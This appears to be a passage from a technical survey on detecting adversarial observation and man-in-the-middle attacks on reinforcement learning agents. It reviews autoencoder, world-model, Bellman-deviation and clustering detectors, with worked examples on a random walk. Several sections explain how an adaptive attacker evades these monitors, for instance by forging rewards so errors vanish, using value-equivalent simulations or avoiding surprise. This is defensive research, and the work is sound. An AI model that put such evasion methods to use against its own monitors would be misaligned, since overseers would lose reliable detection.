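A guarantee against missed attacks is harder to get. Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues (2025) claim one in *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation*. Their detector uses five autoencoders that learn to reconstruct the next state given the current one, and it flags a transition if all five reconstruction errors exceed a threshold. To catch a share 1−δ of abnormal transitions, they set the threshold so that a share δ of the errors on clean transitions falls below it.

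With δ = 0.05, 95% of clean errors lie above the threshold. A single autoencoder will therefore flag at least 95% of abnormal transitions if their errors are at least as large as clean ones, but it will also flag 95% of clean transitions. An alarm that went off at random 95% of the time would meet the same guarantee. Prashant and colleagues admit that the false positive rate is high and use five autoencoders to reduce it, but requiring all five errors to exceed the threshold also weakens the guarantee.

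Their detector did fairly well against changed physics and random changes to the agent's actions. Its AUC averaged 0.73 to 0.81 in four environments, compared with 0.65 to 0.80 for the ensemble of Haider and colleagues. They also tested DEXTER, a detector for anomalies in time series introduced in *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning* (Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues, 2024). DEXTER did best of the three on changed actions in three environments, but reached an AUC of only 0.51 to 0.63 on changed physics. No detector was best at everything, and the ensemble scored lower than in its designers' tests, which used severe disturbances.

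*Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) limits missed detections in warning systems for drivers and for robots that grasp objects. With a simulator, its method can keep the share of unsafe situations that trigger no warning below ε using as few as 1/ε data points. This guarantee requires examples of what the system should detect, and future cases must resemble those examples. Future faults may resemble them, but an adaptive attacker has a strong incentive to choose attacks that don't.

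### Detecting and denoising

A false alarm does less harm if the response to it is mild. *Defending Observation Attacks in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Detection and Denoising* (Xiong, Eappen and colleagues, 2022) describes a defence that leaves the policy unchanged and repairs only suspicious observations. The detector is a recurrent autoencoder that learns to reproduce sequences of normal observations. It raises an alarm if any reading differs from its reconstruction by more than a threshold. A second network, the denoiser, then estimates the true observation and passes it to the policy.

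The defence falls between the model-based and model-free categories. It learns how observations normally follow one another under the policy, but it does not take actions as input, so it never estimates P(s′|s,a).

The denoiser has to learn from attacked observations. To avoid attacking a robot while it moves, Xiong and colleagues recorded normal observations and applied two kinds of attack to the recordings. They tested the defence against these two attacks and two others, on five simulated robots with two types of policy, PPO and TD3. The defence helped in every case where the attacker didn't know about it. For example, a learned attacker cut the reward of a HalfCheetah TD3 agent to 1,017, and the defence raised it to 8,174.

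Without an attack, the detectors classified at least 95% of observations correctly, and the agents kept 91% to 100% of their reward. An error rate of 5% means about 50 false alarms in an episode of 1,000 steps, but each one only replaces a good observation with a slightly less accurate one.

Under the most damaging of the four attacks, the defence earned more reward than ATLA in five of ten comparisons. Four of those wins came from TD3 agents, whereas ATLA trains its agents with PPO. Among PPO agents, the defence won only one of five comparisons.

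Xiong and colleagues also tested adaptive attackers, who computed the attack through the denoiser while trying to keep the detector's reconstruction error small. In the worst case, a defended TD3 agent controlling the four-legged Ant robot earned 28% less than it did under the ordinary attack. Xiong and colleagues conclude that the defence is reasonably robust, and suggest that the attack is difficult because both networks involve randomness and the attacker must fool the detector and the policy together.

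Their results also suggest that the adaptive attacks were weak. In 23 of 40 cases, the agent earned more under the adaptive attack than under the ordinary one. An attacker who knows the defence can still use the ordinary attack, so the strongest adaptive attack must do at least as much damage as the ordinary one. The 28% is therefore a lower limit on what such an attacker could achieve.

### Agents that already have a model

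If the agent has already learned a model of its environment, as Dyna-Q does, a detector can use that model at little extra cost. DreamerV3, a widely used agent of this kind, summarises everything it has seen in a memory h. From h it predicts a compact description z of the current situation, then corrects the prediction when the observation x arrives. The KL divergence between the corrected and the predicted distributions,

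KL[ q(z|h,x) ‖ p(z|h) ],

measures how much the observation surprised the agent.

*World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition* (Zollicoffer, Chopra and colleagues, 2025) uses this surprise to ignore faulty sensors. If the agent has several sensors, it drops those that make the surprise unusually large. If it has only one, it rejects an observation when the model's error in reconstructing it is more than five standard deviations above the normal average, and then acts on its own prediction. In simulated driving with glare, occlusion and other noise, both methods kept rewards higher than the alternatives did.

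Predictions drift from reality if the agent relies on them for long. In the walk, each step adds noise with a variance of 0.7, so after five rejected observations the true position typically differs from the predicted one by almost two places. Zollicoffer and colleagues realign the memory as soon as the agent accepts an observation again. An attacker could exploit the agent's reliance on predictions by sending obviously false observations, which force it to keep acting without usable ones.

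The experiments used noise rather than attacks, and those with several sensors always had at least one working. The closest they came to a replay attack was delayed images, which repeat old frames for several steps and reduced the reward of every method. The single-sensor test is likely to have particular trouble with replays because it calculates the reconstruction error without the agent's memory, so a false frame that looks ordinary on its own would pass.

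*Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models* (2023) avoids choosing a threshold. It compares how surprising an observation is given the agent's memory with how surprising it would be without any memory, and flags the observation if the memory made the prediction worse. Suppose that, without memory, a walker's eleven positions are all equally likely, at about 0.09 each. With memory, landing one place off target has a probability of 0.15 and passes, but landing two places off has a probability of 0.05 and triggers an alarm. Away from the edges, 10% of clean steps would trigger an alarm, and without a threshold the defender has no direct way to lower that rate.

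### Attacking the learned model

Two studies from 2026 show how vulnerable agents with learned models are to observation attacks. In *WMAttack*, Guo, Fu and colleagues (2026) used a program to search for the most damaging attack settings, reusing what had worked on similar tasks. Against DreamerV3 on 26 Atari games, the resulting attacks caused an average normalised reward loss of 1.03, compared with 0.45 for random search through the same settings. Part of this difference may come from larger perturbations, because the program could also change the perturbation budget. The program also found damaging attacks on three other agents with learned models. Guo and colleagues conclude that badly tuned attacks make such agents look more robust than they are.

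*ARB4WM* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) compared attacks on different parts of four Dreamer-style agents, giving the attacker full access to each agent's network. Averaged over a range of perturbation sizes, the most robust agent scored 0.82 of the maximum on one set of control tasks under random noise, but only 0.35 to 0.42 under the five attacks. A defence that copes with noise may therefore fail against an attacker.

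One of the five attacks maximises the KL divergence between the corrected and the predicted distributions, the same quantity that a surprise detector monitors. It did the most damage in only 4 of 80 combinations of agent and task. Attacks that lowered the agent's estimate of future reward did the most damage in 32, and attacks that made its choice of action more random did so in 28. An attacker therefore has little reason to choose the attack that a surprise detector should notice most easily. The other attacks may also raise the surprise, but an adaptive attacker could penalise surprise when computing the attack, much as Xiong and colleagues' adaptive attackers did with the reconstruction error.

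The defences in *ARB4WM* only alter the image, by compressing it, filtering it or adding noise. They recovered some of the lost reward, but less when the attacker took them into account. Neither study attacks a separate detector such as the ensemble of Haider and colleagues. That detector is also made of neural networks and takes its input from the observations the attacker controls, so there is no obvious reason it should be safer.

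False observations also affect later decisions through the agent's memory. When the attack on the reward estimate altered every frame, it lowered the average score of the most robust of the four agents to 0.44 of the maximum across four control tasks. The score was 0.68 when the attack covered only the first half of the episode and 0.74 when it covered only the second half, so early attacks did more lasting damage. Altering every second frame also gave 0.68, but altering every fourth gave 0.89, because the clean frames in between partly corrected the memory. Rejecting false frames therefore helps most if the agent still receives genuine ones often enough to correct its predictions.

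## Can an agent detect an attack from its own value function?

A detector that learns the dynamics needs extra networks, which an attacker can also target. An agent trained by Q-learning can instead check the predictions of its own value function, since Q(s,a) predicts the next reward plus the discounted value of the next state. If an attacker feeds the agent a faulty simulation, these predictions should start to be wrong on average, and the agent can detect this without a transition model.

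### Averaging the prediction errors

Rani and Franceschetti turned this idea into an algorithm in 2023, under the name Bellman deviation detection, and extended it in 2026. After each transition the agent calculates

d = Q̂(s,a) − r − γ · V̂(s′),

where Q̂ is its learned Q-function and V̂(s′) is the highest Q̂ value available in s′. This is the temporal-difference error, the same quantity that Q-learning uses to correct its estimates during training. The detector sorts the errors by state-action pair, averages them within each pair and ignores pairs with too few visits. It raises an alarm if the largest remaining average, positive or negative, exceeds a threshold.

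In the walk, solving the Bellman equation gives these values under the best policy:

| Distance from the centre | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 7.98 | 6.98 | 5.72 | 4.26 | 2.67 | 0 |

A walker at −1 earns 4 and steps right. If it lands on the centre, d is 6.98 − 4 − 0.4 · 7.98, or about −0.21. Landing one place off the centre gives 0.19, and two places off gives 0.69. The average of these errors, weighted by their probabilities, is exactly zero.

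Now suppose the attacker reports −1 whenever the walker stands at 1, as in the earlier example. The step right then usually ends on 2, and the average of d rises to 0.72. If only half of the reported visits to −1 are false, the average is still 0.36. The attack shows up one step after the false report, when the agent's action leads to a worse state than predicted. The report itself doesn't reveal the attack, because 1 and −1 have the same value and reward.

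### Where the threshold comes from

The learned Q-function is never exact, so the averages are not zero even without an attack. Let Q\* and V\* be the true values, and let ε be an upper limit on the error of Q̂ for every pair. With enough visits, the clean average for a pair settles at

[ Q̂(s,a) − Q\*(s,a) ] + γ · Σ P(s′|s,a) · [ V\*(s′) − V̂(s′) ].

The first bracket is at most ε in size, and the sum is an average of errors that are each at most ε. The whole expression therefore cannot exceed (1+γ)ε, which is the alarm threshold. With γ = 0.4 and ε = 0.1, the threshold is 0.14.

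In the man-in-the-middle attack that Rani and Franceschetti study, the agent's feedback comes from the attacker's estimate P̂ of the transition model. The average then contains an additional term,

φ(s,a) = Σ [ P(s′|s,a) − P̂(s′|s,a) ] · [ r(s,a,s′) + γ · V\*(s′) ],

which measures how far the attacker's mistakes shift the expected value. The errors in Q̂ can hide at most (1+γ)ε of this shift. What remains is certain to exceed the threshold if the shift is larger than 2(1+γ)ε. The 2026 paper writes Φ for the smallest absolute shift over all pairs and states the condition for guaranteed detection as

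Φ > 2(1+γ)ε.

In the example, Φ must exceed 0.28, which would take a crude error by the attacker. Moving probability from the centre to a position two places away lowers the value by 0.4 · (7.98 − 5.72), or about 0.90, per unit of probability moved. A walker told to stay at the centre actually lands two places off 10% of the time. To produce a shift of 0.28, the attacker's simulation would have to put it there about 41% of the time. The condition requires an error of that size for every pair.

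An attacker can do much better by counting how often each next state follows each state-action pair. Rani and Franceschetti's attacker uses these observed frequencies, and assumes that all next states are equally likely for pairs it has never seen. They prove that this minimises the expected squared shift. The shift shrinks in proportion to 1/√n after n visits to a pair. For staying at the centre, the typical shift is about 0.29/√n, or 0.03 after 100 visits. The agent's Q-function would then have to be accurate to about 0.01 to detect it. Rani and Franceschetti also derive how much learning time the agent needs to keep up with the attacker, and compare this with model-based detection.

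The optimality proof treats every pair separately, but an attacker who guesses that the walker's random slips follow the same pattern everywhere can pool all observations. After 1,000 steps, the typical shift at the centre would be about 0.009 with pooling, compared with about 0.05 for an attacker who has seen the pair an average of 30 times.

The 2023 version was harder to use because its threshold depended on a lower bound on the attacker's model error, which a defender can hardly know before the attack. It measured this error by the second-smallest singular value of P − P̂, which in the walk is zero unless at least ten rows of the attacker's table contain linearly independent errors. The 2026 threshold depends only on γ and ε. Rani (2023), in *Secure Reinforcement Learning And The Detection Of Man-In-The-Middle Attacks*, extends the approach to linear systems and derives a similar condition.

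### Attacks that start late or come and go

An attack is unlikely to start at the same moment as the detector. Rani and Franceschetti prove that a delayed start makes no difference in the long run, because the share of clean visits in each average eventually approaches zero. In practice it can make a large difference, because the detector responds more slowly the longer the system has run safely. Suppose a pair has an average of zero over 10,000 clean visits, and an attack then shifts its errors by 0.5. With a threshold of 0.14, the alarm goes off only after about 3,900 attacked visits.

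An average over only the last 1,000 visits would react after about 280 visits. CUSUM also avoids the problem, because its sum never falls below zero. *Reinforcement Learning with an Abrupt Model Change* (2023) applies CUSUM to the rewards of a Q-learning agent, using a version that doesn't require knowing the distributions. If the average reward may rise or fall, it keeps a separate sum for each direction. After an alarm, the agent resets its Q-table and learns again, so, like RL-CD, it would adapt to a man-in-the-middle attacker's simulation.

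If the attacker is active for only a share ν of the time, clean visits dilute the shift, and the condition becomes

ν · Φ > 2(1+γ)ε.

In the example, an attack that runs a quarter of the time must therefore produce a shift of more than 1.12. At the centre, the fake walker would have to land, on average, on states with lower values than those two places away.

The proof of this result assumes that the attacker is active during the same share ν of visits to every pair. An attacker can instead strike only when the walker is at the centre. The conclusion still holds because the overall share is a weighted average of the shares for the individual pairs, so at least one pair has a share of ν or more, and one such pair is enough to trigger the alarm.

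### Is the condition necessary?

Given enough visits, Rani and Franceschetti's condition is sufficient to guarantee detection without false alarms. They also call it necessary, but it isn't, because the alarm depends on the largest average, while Φ is the smallest shift. If the attacker copies 32 pairs perfectly and makes a large mistake on the remaining one, Φ is zero, but the detector will still raise an alarm once the agent has visited that pair often enough.

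Calling the condition "necessary" makes some sense because the theorem allows the agent to use "any arbitrary policy". An agent might visit only the pair with the smallest shift, so a guarantee for every possible policy has to cover that pair. Even so, an attack may still be detected when the condition fails. The proof just can't guarantee it, because the errors in Q̂ might cancel the shift. For a known policy, the useful quantity is the largest shift among the pairs that the policy keeps visiting.

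The paper's simulation of the walk illustrates the difference. The agent learned from five episodes of 1,000 steps and the attacker from one. The largest average stayed below the threshold without an attack and settled above it under attack. Rani and Franceschetti say the detector worked because their condition was met. But the two ends of the walk are absorbing, so every action there leaves the agent where it is. An attacker who has seen each action tried once at one end can copy the rows for that end exactly, which makes Φ zero. If the attacker in the simulation saw this, the detector worked even though the condition failed.

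They then ran 1,000 trials for each of many combinations of learning times. Detection became more likely as the agent's learning time grew relative to the attacker's, and a straight line separated the combinations with high and low detection rates. The trials counted detections but not false alarms, and they included no late or intermittent attacks. A discount factor of 0.4 also makes the task easy, since rewards more than a few steps away hardly matter.

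A defender can exploit the gap between the smallest and the largest shift by choosing actions the attacker has rarely seen. Suppose the attacker has only watched a trained walker, which never steps away from the centre. If the agent orders a step right from 1, the attacker has no data for that step, so it makes the fake walker land anywhere with equal probability. The shift is about 0.54, well above the 0.28 needed. Much like a watermark, this makes the attack easier to detect but lowers the agent's expected return, here by 0.72 for each such step.

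### Changes that leave the average alone

Suppose an action normally leads with equal probability to a state worth 10 or a state worth 0, but in the attacker's simulation it always leads to a third state worth 5. All the rewards are equal and the expected next value is 5 in both cases, so the average of d doesn't change, however long the attack lasts. A likelihood test would raise an alarm after a single transition, because the action could never lead to the third state before the attack.

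The agent could still catch this attack without a transition model by checking the spread of its errors as well as their average. With γ = 0.4, d normally jumps between −2 and 2 around its mean, but under attack it stays constant. Other attacks leave the spread unchanged. A walker told to stay at the centre normally lands on 1 and on −1 with probability 0.15 each. If the attacker's simulation makes it land on 1 with probability 0.30 and never on −1, the distribution of d doesn't change, because the two positions have the same value. CUSUM with the correct probabilities would gather about 0.21 units of evidence per visit to the centre and reach the earlier threshold of 9.21 after about 44 visits.

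*The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2020) calls two models value equivalent, for a given set of policies and functions, if they produce the same Bellman updates. This lets an agent use a simpler model without planning any worse. But an attacker's simulation can also differ from the real environment and still be value equivalent to it, so a detector that relies on the agent's value function can miss the attack.

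Each row of the walk's transition model has eleven probabilities that add up to 1, so ten are free. The deviation test checks a single weighted sum of them, which leaves nine free numbers per row. Across 33 rows, an attacker could in principle get 297 of the 330 free numbers wrong without changing any of the weighted sums.

Grimm and colleagues also prove that adding policies or functions can only shrink the set of equivalent models, and that with enough of them only the true model remains. To detect the one-sided simulation, the agent could therefore learn a second value function for an invented reward, such as its position on the line from −5 to 5, which would give positions 1 and −1 different values. Each new function adds one check per row, but the agent must also learn another set of values. With ten suitable functions, the checks would determine the whole row, and the detector would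 have as much information as one with a transition model.

### Does the defender need to know ε?

The algorithm needs an upper limit on the error of Q̂, and Rani and Franceschetti suggest that a defender could obtain one by bootstrap methods, which repeat an estimate on resampled data. Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues (2022), in *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?*, give reasons for doubt. Their results concern the value of a fixed policy. The error of a learned value function is often impossible to measure, they point out, because calculating the true values requires the underlying MDP. What an agent can estimate is the Bellman error, the average difference between the two sides of the Bellman equation. If C is the largest Bellman error over all pairs, they prove that the largest value error lies between

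C/(1+γ) and C/(1−γ).

With C = 1 and γ = 0.99, this range runs from about 0.5 to 100. The range is wide because errors can cancel. If Q̂ is too high by 1 everywhere, both sides of the Bellman equation are too high by nearly the same amount, so the Bellman error is only 0.01.

The same cancellation makes the deviation detector less sensitive than it needs to be. The clean average for a pair settles at the Bellman error of Q̂. In the last example, every clean average would settle at 0.01, while the threshold would be 1.99. An attack could shift the averages by nearly 200 times their normal size without causing an alarm.

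A defender with clean recordings can do better by comparing each pair's average with its own clean average. Under attack, the difference between the two is

Σ [ P(s′|s,a) − P̂(s′|s,a) ] · [ r(s,a,s′) + γ · V̂(s′) ],

and ε does not appear in it. Rani and Franceschetti define nearly the same gap, with V\* in place of V̂, but use it to analyse the attacker and not to set the threshold. Any gap other than zero will eventually show, however inaccurate Q̂ is. For example, an attacker who overestimates the chance of staying at the centre by 0.10 and underestimates the chance of landing one place off by the same amount causes a gap of 0.04. A threshold of 0.14 may never catch this. With a reliable clean average for comparison, roughly 500 visits would be enough.

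However, the defender now needs clean experience of every pair it wants to monitor. Fujimoto and colleagues show that if a dataset lacks relevant transitions, a value function can satisfy the Bellman equation on all the recorded ones and still be arbitrarily wrong. A defender who inferred a small ε from such a dataset would set the threshold too low and get false alarms as soon as the agent encountered transitions missing from the dataset.

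*Testing Stationarity and Change Point Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) does not need a known error limit. It estimates the optimal Q-function separately from the data before and after each possible change point, and measures the difference between the two. It uses a bootstrap to estimate how large that difference would normally be if nothing had changed. The test keeps false alarms under control even when the Q-functions are rough approximations, although better approximations make it more likely to detect a real change. It needs enough data on both sides of the change to estimate a whole Q-function. It cannot detect changes that leave the optimal Q-function the same, such as replacing 10 and 0 with a certain 5.

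### Rewards, states and visits

Everything so far assumes that the reward matches the reported transition. If the attacker falsifies the states but not the rewards, detection is much easier. An agent that believes it is at the centre expects to earn 5, but if the walker is actually at 4, it earns 1 and the error jumps by 4 in a single step.

If the attacker can choose the rewards freely and knows Q̂, on the other hand, the detector is useless. Reporting

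r = Q̂(s,a) − γ · V̂(s′)

sets every error to exactly zero. Rani and Franceschetti's guarantee covers the case in between, where the attacker invents the states but the rewards still follow the true reward function, apart from random noise. In a deployed system that no longer receives rewards, the defender would have to calculate them from the reported states. This requires knowing the reward function, which the paper assumes the agent does not.

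The detector also needs many visits to each pair. At the centre, d varies between steps with a standard deviation of about 0.29, so it takes about 850 visits to bring the standard error of the average down to 0.01. A single clean landing two places off gives 0.69, almost five times the threshold, so the algorithm has to ignore pairs with fewer visits than a minimum the user chooses. A trained walker reaches 4 or −4 only about once in 2,500 steps, so these positions would stay unmonitored for a long time. If it reaches an end of the line, it stays there, and the other pairs get no more visits until someone restarts it. Rani and Franceschetti also allow reward noise with infinite variance. The averages still converge in that case, but possibly too slowly for the guarantee to be of much practical use.

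With camera images or joint angles, the same state may never occur twice, so there is nothing to average. Rani and Franceschetti name neural networks and continuous states as future work. Standard comparisons do not yet include detectors based on the value function either. *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) is a benchmark with eight anomaly detectors, which monitor signals such as prediction errors, reconstruction errors and the density of normal data. None uses the value function, although the agent in the demonstration is a DQN and therefore has one.

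### Switching policies when results disappoint

An older method, the meta-learned advantage hierarchy (MLAH), uses the same kind of error to choose between policies. Havens, Jiang and Sarkar (2018) introduced it in *Online Robust Policy Learning in the Presence of Unknown Adversaries* for an agent that keeps learning while an attacker sometimes falsifies its observations. An ordinary agent has to learn a single policy for both normal operation and attacks, and that policy may suit neither. MLAH has a sub-policy for each and a master policy that chooses between them.

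The master never sees the observations. Its only inputs are two numbers, the recent advantage of each sub-policy, which builds on the error

ζ = r + γ · V(s′) − V(s).

This is the temporal-difference error with the sign reversed and the state's value in place of the Q-value. The advantage adds up these errors over several steps, giving less weight to later ones. A negative advantage means the outcome was worse than the sub-policy's value estimate. The master uses reinforcement learning, rather than a fixed threshold, to learn which choice earns more reward for each pair of advantages.

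MLAH depends on genuine rewards, and Havens and colleagues explicitly rule out attacks on the reward channel. They argue that MLAH is harder to fool than visual foresight, which a series of plausible false frames might deceive. Even if every false state looks plausible, the agent's rewards will be lower than it expects. To stay hidden, the attacker would have to keep reporting states from which the agent expects rewards as low as those it receives, which they consider very hard or infeasible. How hard it is to exploit this blind spot in the value function depends on the task, since a task with many low-value states gives the attacker many such reports to choose from. Havens and colleagues also concede that the agent notices an attack only after it has started to lose reward, and that it may need long attacks before it learns to interpret the advantages.

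Their main results don't test detection. An oracle signalled to the master whether an attack was under way, so the comparison shows only how much separate policies help when detection is perfect. When the attack switched on or off with a probability of 0.5% per step, the agent with the oracle kept 99% of its normal return in tests without an attack, while an ordinary PPO agent kept 47%. During training, which included the attacks, the figures were 55% and 24%.

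A separate experiment tested the learned master on a pole-balancing task, with attacks of 5,000 steps and pauses of 10,000. The master started with two random sub-policies and, after some initial learning, used one during attacks and the other during pauses, with few exceptions. Havens and colleagues show this only in a plot of the choices over time, and don't report a false positive rate or a detection delay. The attacks added random noise or a bias to the observations and were not designed to mislead the policy or the master.

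In *Learning to Cope with Adversarial Attacks*, Lee, Havens and colleagues (2019) tested MLAH on a 21-by-21 grid where the agent has to reach the centre. One attack mirrored the agent's reported position, so an agent to the left of the goal believed it was on the right and walked away from it. With attacks every 10,000 steps, MLAH mostly kept its normal reward because one sub-policy learned to do the reverse of what the false position suggested. The master sometimes chose the wrong sub-policy for a while, but recovered after enough bad results. Rewards dropped when the intervals fell below about 250 steps. Lee and colleagues suspect that the master could no longer tell normal conditions from attacks and trained both sub-policies on a mixture of the two.

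They also found that the sub-policies can swap roles during training. The one that handled attacks early on may later handle normal operation, as long as the reward stays high. An operator therefore can't treat the master's choice as an alarm without separately checking which sub-policy currently handles attacks.

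## Can stored transitions replace a dynamics model?

A value function reduces each next state to a single number, so a detector that relies on it misses attacks that leave this number unchanged on average. A defender can avoid this loss of information by storing transitions and checking whether each new one resembles them. Majadas and colleagues do this with k-means, a simple and long-established clustering method.

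### How the clustering detector works

The defender first runs the trained agent without an attack and records each transition as a list of numbers: state, action, next state and reward. In acrobot, a two-jointed arm that has to swing itself upwards, the state has six readings, so a transition has 14 numbers. k-means then places k centres among the recorded transitions, aiming for the smallest total squared distance between the transitions and their nearest centres. Each cluster i gets a radius, the average distance of its n_i members from their centre c_i:

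β_i = (1/n_i) · Σ d(τ_j, c_i),

where τ_j is the j-th transition in the cluster and d is the ordinary Euclidean distance. In operation, the detector finds the centre nearest to each new transition and raises an alarm if the distance exceeds that cluster's radius. The agent stops at the first alarm. Majadas and colleagues set the radii in advance because a single attack on a safety-critical system can be disastrous, so the defender can't wait for real attacks to tune them.

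The method doesn't need examples of attacks or access to the policy's parameters. But every transition includes the reward, so the defender still needs the reward after training.

### A false state that looks familiar

A maze example from Majadas and colleagues shows why the detector stores transitions and not just states. On its way to the goal, the agent moves up from cell 21 (row 2, column 1) to cell 11. The attacker reports cell 01 whenever the agent enters cell 11. A detector with one centre for every legitimate state never reacts, because cell 01 is a legitimate state and its distance from the nearest centre is zero. But a single step up can't lead from 21 to 01, so a detector with one centre for every legitimate transition raises an alarm immediately. If row and column numbers represent the cells, the reported transition is at a distance of 1 from the nearest stored one.

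An earlier defence, *Instance-based defense against adversarial attacks in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measures how far a state lies from those the agent has already encountered, so it is likely to miss a false state that is close to one of them.

Detectors that use transitions also did better in larger tests. Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026), in *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, compared fifteen detectors in six environments, using sensor faults, shifted readings and stuck actuators. A detector that measures how far single states are from their normal average reached a mean AUC of 0.827, while the ensemble of Haider and colleagues, which predicts transitions, reached 0.917. The gap was wide in Acrobot (0.645 and 0.904) but small in Humanoid (0.959 and 0.981). When Mittag and colleagues removed the action from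 their own transition detector, its AUC fell by only 0.010, probably because a trained policy nearly always takes the same action in the same state.

Detection is also often harder than it is in the maze. In their earlier benchmark, Mittag and colleagues replaced a simulated moon lander's readings with readings from a few steps before, and the best of eight detectors reached an AUC of only 0.697. Delayed readings are familiar, like cell 01, but they also follow one another correctly. The only mismatch is between the readings and the action, and one engine burst changes the lander's next position very little.

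### What the experiments measured

Majadas and colleagues tested the detector in a 10×10 grid world, mountain car, cart-pole and acrobot. They ran each trained agent for 200 clean episodes and report about 25,000 transitions per environment. This figure is puzzling for the grid world, because training episodes there last at most 30 steps, and 200 episodes of that length would give at most 6,000 transitions.

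All the attacks add noise to the observed state. The uniform attack does so at every step, the strategically timed attack only when the agent strongly prefers one action, and the Q-value attack only when the agent expects a high return. These three pick their perturbations at random from six prepared ones. The multi-objective attack instead learns which perturbations do the most damage at the least cost, and it comes in two versions, with a high or a low weight on damage. With 1,024 clusters and the radii as thresholds, the detector caught these shares of the attacks:

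| Attack | Grid world | Cart-pole | Mountain car | Acrobot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.83 |
| Timed | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| Q-value | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.91 |
| Multi-objective, low damage | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Multi-objective, high damage | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.74 | 0.88 |

The multi-objective attack was among the easiest to detect, even though it was designed to avoid detection by attacking sparingly. It drives the agent into states it rarely visits, where the agent's transitions look unusual.

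These figures come without false positive rates, and a detector that flagged every transition would score 1.00 throughout. Majadas and colleagues measured false positives in a separate analysis with 64, 256 and 1,024 clusters, but used one threshold for all clusters instead of the radii. More clusters generally gave better results. With 1,024, the AUC exceeded 0.8 in the grid world and cart-pole, but was lower in mountain car, and in acrobot under the uniform and timed attacks. For the timed attack in acrobot, the detection rate was perfect but the AUC was among the weaker ones, which suggests that the radii there were so small that many clean transitions exceeded them too.

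### An alarm every few steps

The mean distance from a cluster's centre makes a poor threshold because some members must exceed it unless all are equally far from the centre. Suppose one cluster holds all the stored transitions in which the walker is at the centre of the line and chooses to stay there. They differ only in where the walker lands. The average landing position is 0 and the average distance from it is 0.5, so every landing away from the centre triggers an alarm. These landings make up 40% of clean transitions. In a bell-shaped cluster, between 42% and 50% of clean transitions would trigger an alarm, depending on the number of dimensions.

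If 40% of normal steps exceed the threshold independently of one another, the chance of 20 steps without an alarm is 0.6²⁰, or about 0.00004. The agent would stop after two or three steps on average. Neighbouring transitions are not independent, but a 200-step episode would still be unlikely to finish without an alarm.

Majadas and colleagues also plot the distances over time, and the curves clearly rise when the attacks begin. But each point averages 1,000 transitions, which is at least five episodes of mountain car. The detector has to decide from a single transition, where the rise is much harder to tell from ordinary variation.

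The grid world is an exception. With 512 or more clusters, the clustering error is zero, so every distinct clean transition has its own centre with a radius of zero. The detector is then a lookup table that flags any transition it has not stored. The 16% of uniform attacks it missed must have produced transitions identical to stored ones, and an attacker with a copy of the table could choose only attacks that do this.

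A stricter threshold is the obvious remedy for the other environments. In their comparison of fifteen detectors, Mittag and colleagues set most thresholds so that 5% of separate clean steps exceeded them. Even that rate is far too high for an agent that stops at the first alarm, since the chance of 200 clean steps without an alarm is again about 0.00004. To finish 99% of clean 200-step episodes, the agent could have only about one false alarm per 20,000 steps. With 25,000 recorded transitions, the largest one or two distances would determine such a threshold.

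Averaging the detector's score over several steps helps more. When Mittag and colleagues averaged it over the last 20 steps, the AUC for medium-strength disturbances rose from 0.929 to 0.969, but the average detection delay also rose, from 2.2 to 6.2 steps. The averaging is worthwhile for a system that can survive four more steps of attack.

*Defending Against Adversarial Attacks on Policies Through Density Estimation*, an earlier workshop paper by Villanueva, Villacañas and colleagues, from the same group as the clustering detector, compares several ways of measuring how densely stored transitions surround a new one. It raises an alarm only if the density is lower than for any clean transition. For k-means with one threshold for all clusters, the limit is therefore the largest clean distance. In mountain car, this version reached a balanced accuracy (the average of the shares of attacked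 and clean transitions classified correctly) of 1.00. Scaling each cluster by its own largest distance lowered the score to between 0.72 and 0.85, so a separate radius for every cluster may not help even when the radius is the largest distance instead of the mean.

These scores can't be compared directly with the later ones, because the agents and the noise were different. Villanueva and colleagues also picked the best number of clusters after seeing the results, and calculated the threshold from the same transitions they had used to place the cluster centres. New clean transitions will tend to lie slightly farther from the centres, so a defender should set aside some recordings to calculate the threshold.

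### Which differences count as large?

A Euclidean distance treats differences in position, velocity, action and reward as if they had the same unit. In mountain car, position ranges over 1.8 units and velocity over only 0.14, so an error of 1% of the range adds 0.018 to the distance for position but only 0.0014 for velocity. The clustering error for 1,024 clusters implies that clean transitions typically lie about 0.003 from their cluster's centre, so the detector would probably catch the position error and miss the velocity error. The action numbers cause a similar problem. In the grid world they run from 0 to 3, so some directions are three times as far apart as others, even though the numbering is arbitrary.

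Majadas and colleagues do not describe any rescaling. With eight clusters, their clustering error is more than 4,000 times as large in the grid world as in mountain car, which also suggests that they used raw numbers.

The workshop paper rescales the numbers and gives each action its own yes-or-no entry. Villanueva and colleagues tried two scalings: one maps each variable's clean range to the interval from 0 to 1, and the other measures standard deviations from the mean. A detector that counts stored transitions within a fixed distance scored at least 0.97 in all four of their environments with the better scaling for each. With the worse scaling, it scored between 0.50 and 0.67 in cart-pole and between 0.63 and 0.77 in acrobot. The range scaling was better in cart-pole, where a good policy keeps the pole almost still and anything outside the clean range is suspicious. The standard-deviation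 scaling was better in acrobot, though k-means scored no more than 0.68 there with either scaling. A defender has to choose the scaling before seeing an attack, so the best score in each environment overstates the performance a defender should expect.

### Leaving the usual path

A trained agent repeats the same behaviour, so its recorded transitions cover little else. If an attack pushes the agent into an unfamiliar state and then stops, the genuine transitions that follow still lie far from every cluster centre. Majadas and colleagues count the resulting alarms as false positives, which lowers the AUC. An operator might want these alarms because the agent is in trouble, but a harmless gust of wind could also trigger them. A single unusual transition in the recordings may also form its own cluster with a radius of zero, so that even a slightly different repetition raises an alarm.

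Majadas and colleagues suggest more exploration during training. Villanueva and colleagues instead had the agent take random actions 10% of the time while they recorded 500 episodes. Taking random actions is easy in a simulator but may be dangerous on a real machine.

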